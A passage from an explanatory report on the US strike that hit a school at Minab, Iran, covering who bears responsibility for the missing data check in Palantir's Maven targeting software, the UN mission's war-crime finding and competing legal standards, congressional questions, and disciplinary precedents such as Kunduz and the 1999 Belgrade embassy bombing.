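| Palantir's employees heard users say it and did not correct them | Palantir |
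| The screen hid the entry's date | Palantir for the design, unless an officer had asked for it |
| The screen showed the date and staff disregarded it | The reviewers, and the command if it gave them no time to act on it |
| An officer had asked for a check on old data and the Pentagon had declined | The official who declined |

It is also hard to say who in the government should have noticed that a check was missing between the DIA's database and Palantir's display. The Chief Digital and AI Office gained oversight of the whole Maven system only after the strike. On 28 February responsibility was still divided, and the check could easily have been nobody's job. The DIA could say that it supplied data to many users and did not control their screens. Central Command could say that it had neither built the software nor written the database entry. But Central Command was about to fire missiles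 relying on both, so it had the strongest reason to find out whether anyone had checked that they were current.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible in February, though the source did not say how long it took to build or how many errors it misses. The addition is poor evidence that Palantir should have built the check earlier. In American courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but can use it to show that the precaution was feasible if the other side disputes that. Without this rule, companies would have a reason to leave dangerous products unrepaired.

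A warning based on age alone might not have saved the school. If much of the database is ten years old, software that flagged every old entry would produce so many warnings that tired reviewers would soon ignore them. Some targeting experts instead suggest comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending only the conflicts to a person. This would probably have worked at Minab, where the public information was good. It would help less with a clinic that no map lists, and a reviewer who mistook the absence of a warning for a clean result would make the same mistake as the staff in Tampa.

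### Whether it was a war crime

The UN mission published its report on 17 September. After interviewing 73 people and studying satellite images, videos and munitions, it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard of proof is well below the standard for a criminal conviction. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says the report is not binding, and CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) says the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

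The mission concluded that the attackers meant to hit the school building, but it did not find that they knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as intentionally targeting a school building, which could be misread as a finding that they knew. The mission's case for a war crime depends on recklessness, meaning that the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway.

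Human Rights Watch explains that indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective. A working school is not a military objective, so the term can apply even to a precise missile that hit the building it was aimed at. A defence lawyer would reply that the attackers did choose a specific objective and were wrong about what it was. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would probably have to prove an intentional attack on civilians or a civilian object. The court is an unlikely venue anyway, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

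Just Security agreed that the attackers had probably not taken all feasible precautions. It doubted that anyone had the intent required for a war crime, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Its analysis relies on the preliminary American findings and does not mention the analyst's note. The note slightly weakens the assumption that nobody knew, since one person in the intelligence system had seen the changes, but it does not identify a planner or commander who knew.

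Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the law requires. The UN mission and Human Rights Watch accept recklessness as enough for a war crime, while Just Security applies the stricter test in the Rome Statute, so they could reach different conclusions even if they agreed on every fact about Minab.

The facts are also disputed. The mission attributes awareness of the risk to the United States as a whole, but a criminal court would need a person who was aware of it. The analyst knew that the site had changed and the commander knew that it was on the list for the first day, but neither may have known what the other knew. If confidence in the label really was high at every stage, as Bloomberg's sources said, that counts against recklessness. But an experienced officer who knew that the database was often years out of date, and who dropped the usual checks to save time, may have understood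 the risk without knowing anything about this building. The mission's finding would look much stronger if the Pentagon's report contained an email or a warning showing that someone understood the risk.

The US government rejected the finding without disputing its details. A White House spokesperson said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, which created the mission. Neither explained why the missiles hit a school. An American official who thinks the UN mission was wrong about recklessness has good reason to want the Pentagon's report published, since it probably contains the best evidence of an honest mistake.

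Human Rights Watch adds that a state responsible for violating the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation. The United States does not appear to have offered any to the families.

### Questions from Congress and discipline

Kaine's letter of 24 July asked seven questions and set a deadline of 14 August. He asked about the procedures for reporting and reviewing doubts about a target, why the school stayed on the list, who still had to approve the investigation report and what criteria they were using to judge it. No reply appears to be public. On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at Minab. A week later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". Among Republicans, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that Congress had not received enough information, and in September Representative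 Thomas Massie of Kentucky introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One of its articles links the strike to the removal of civilian protections.

The House's version of the 2027 defence act would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. The House deadline would be easier to avoid than a fixed date, because the 30 days do not begin as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing. Giving the report to the committee also would not make it public.

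No public report names anyone the Pentagon has disciplined over Minab. The Pentagon may be waiting for the investigation to end formally, or it may have taken action privately. Earlier cases don't clearly show what to expect. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the military gave 16 of its personnel administrative punishments and brought no criminal charges.

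The closest precedent is the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999. About eleven months later, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. All seven worked on the intelligence side. If the Pentagon followed that example, it would punish the people who maintained the Minab entry, while the officers who set the timetable, left out the civilian-harm team and approved the strike might go unpunished.
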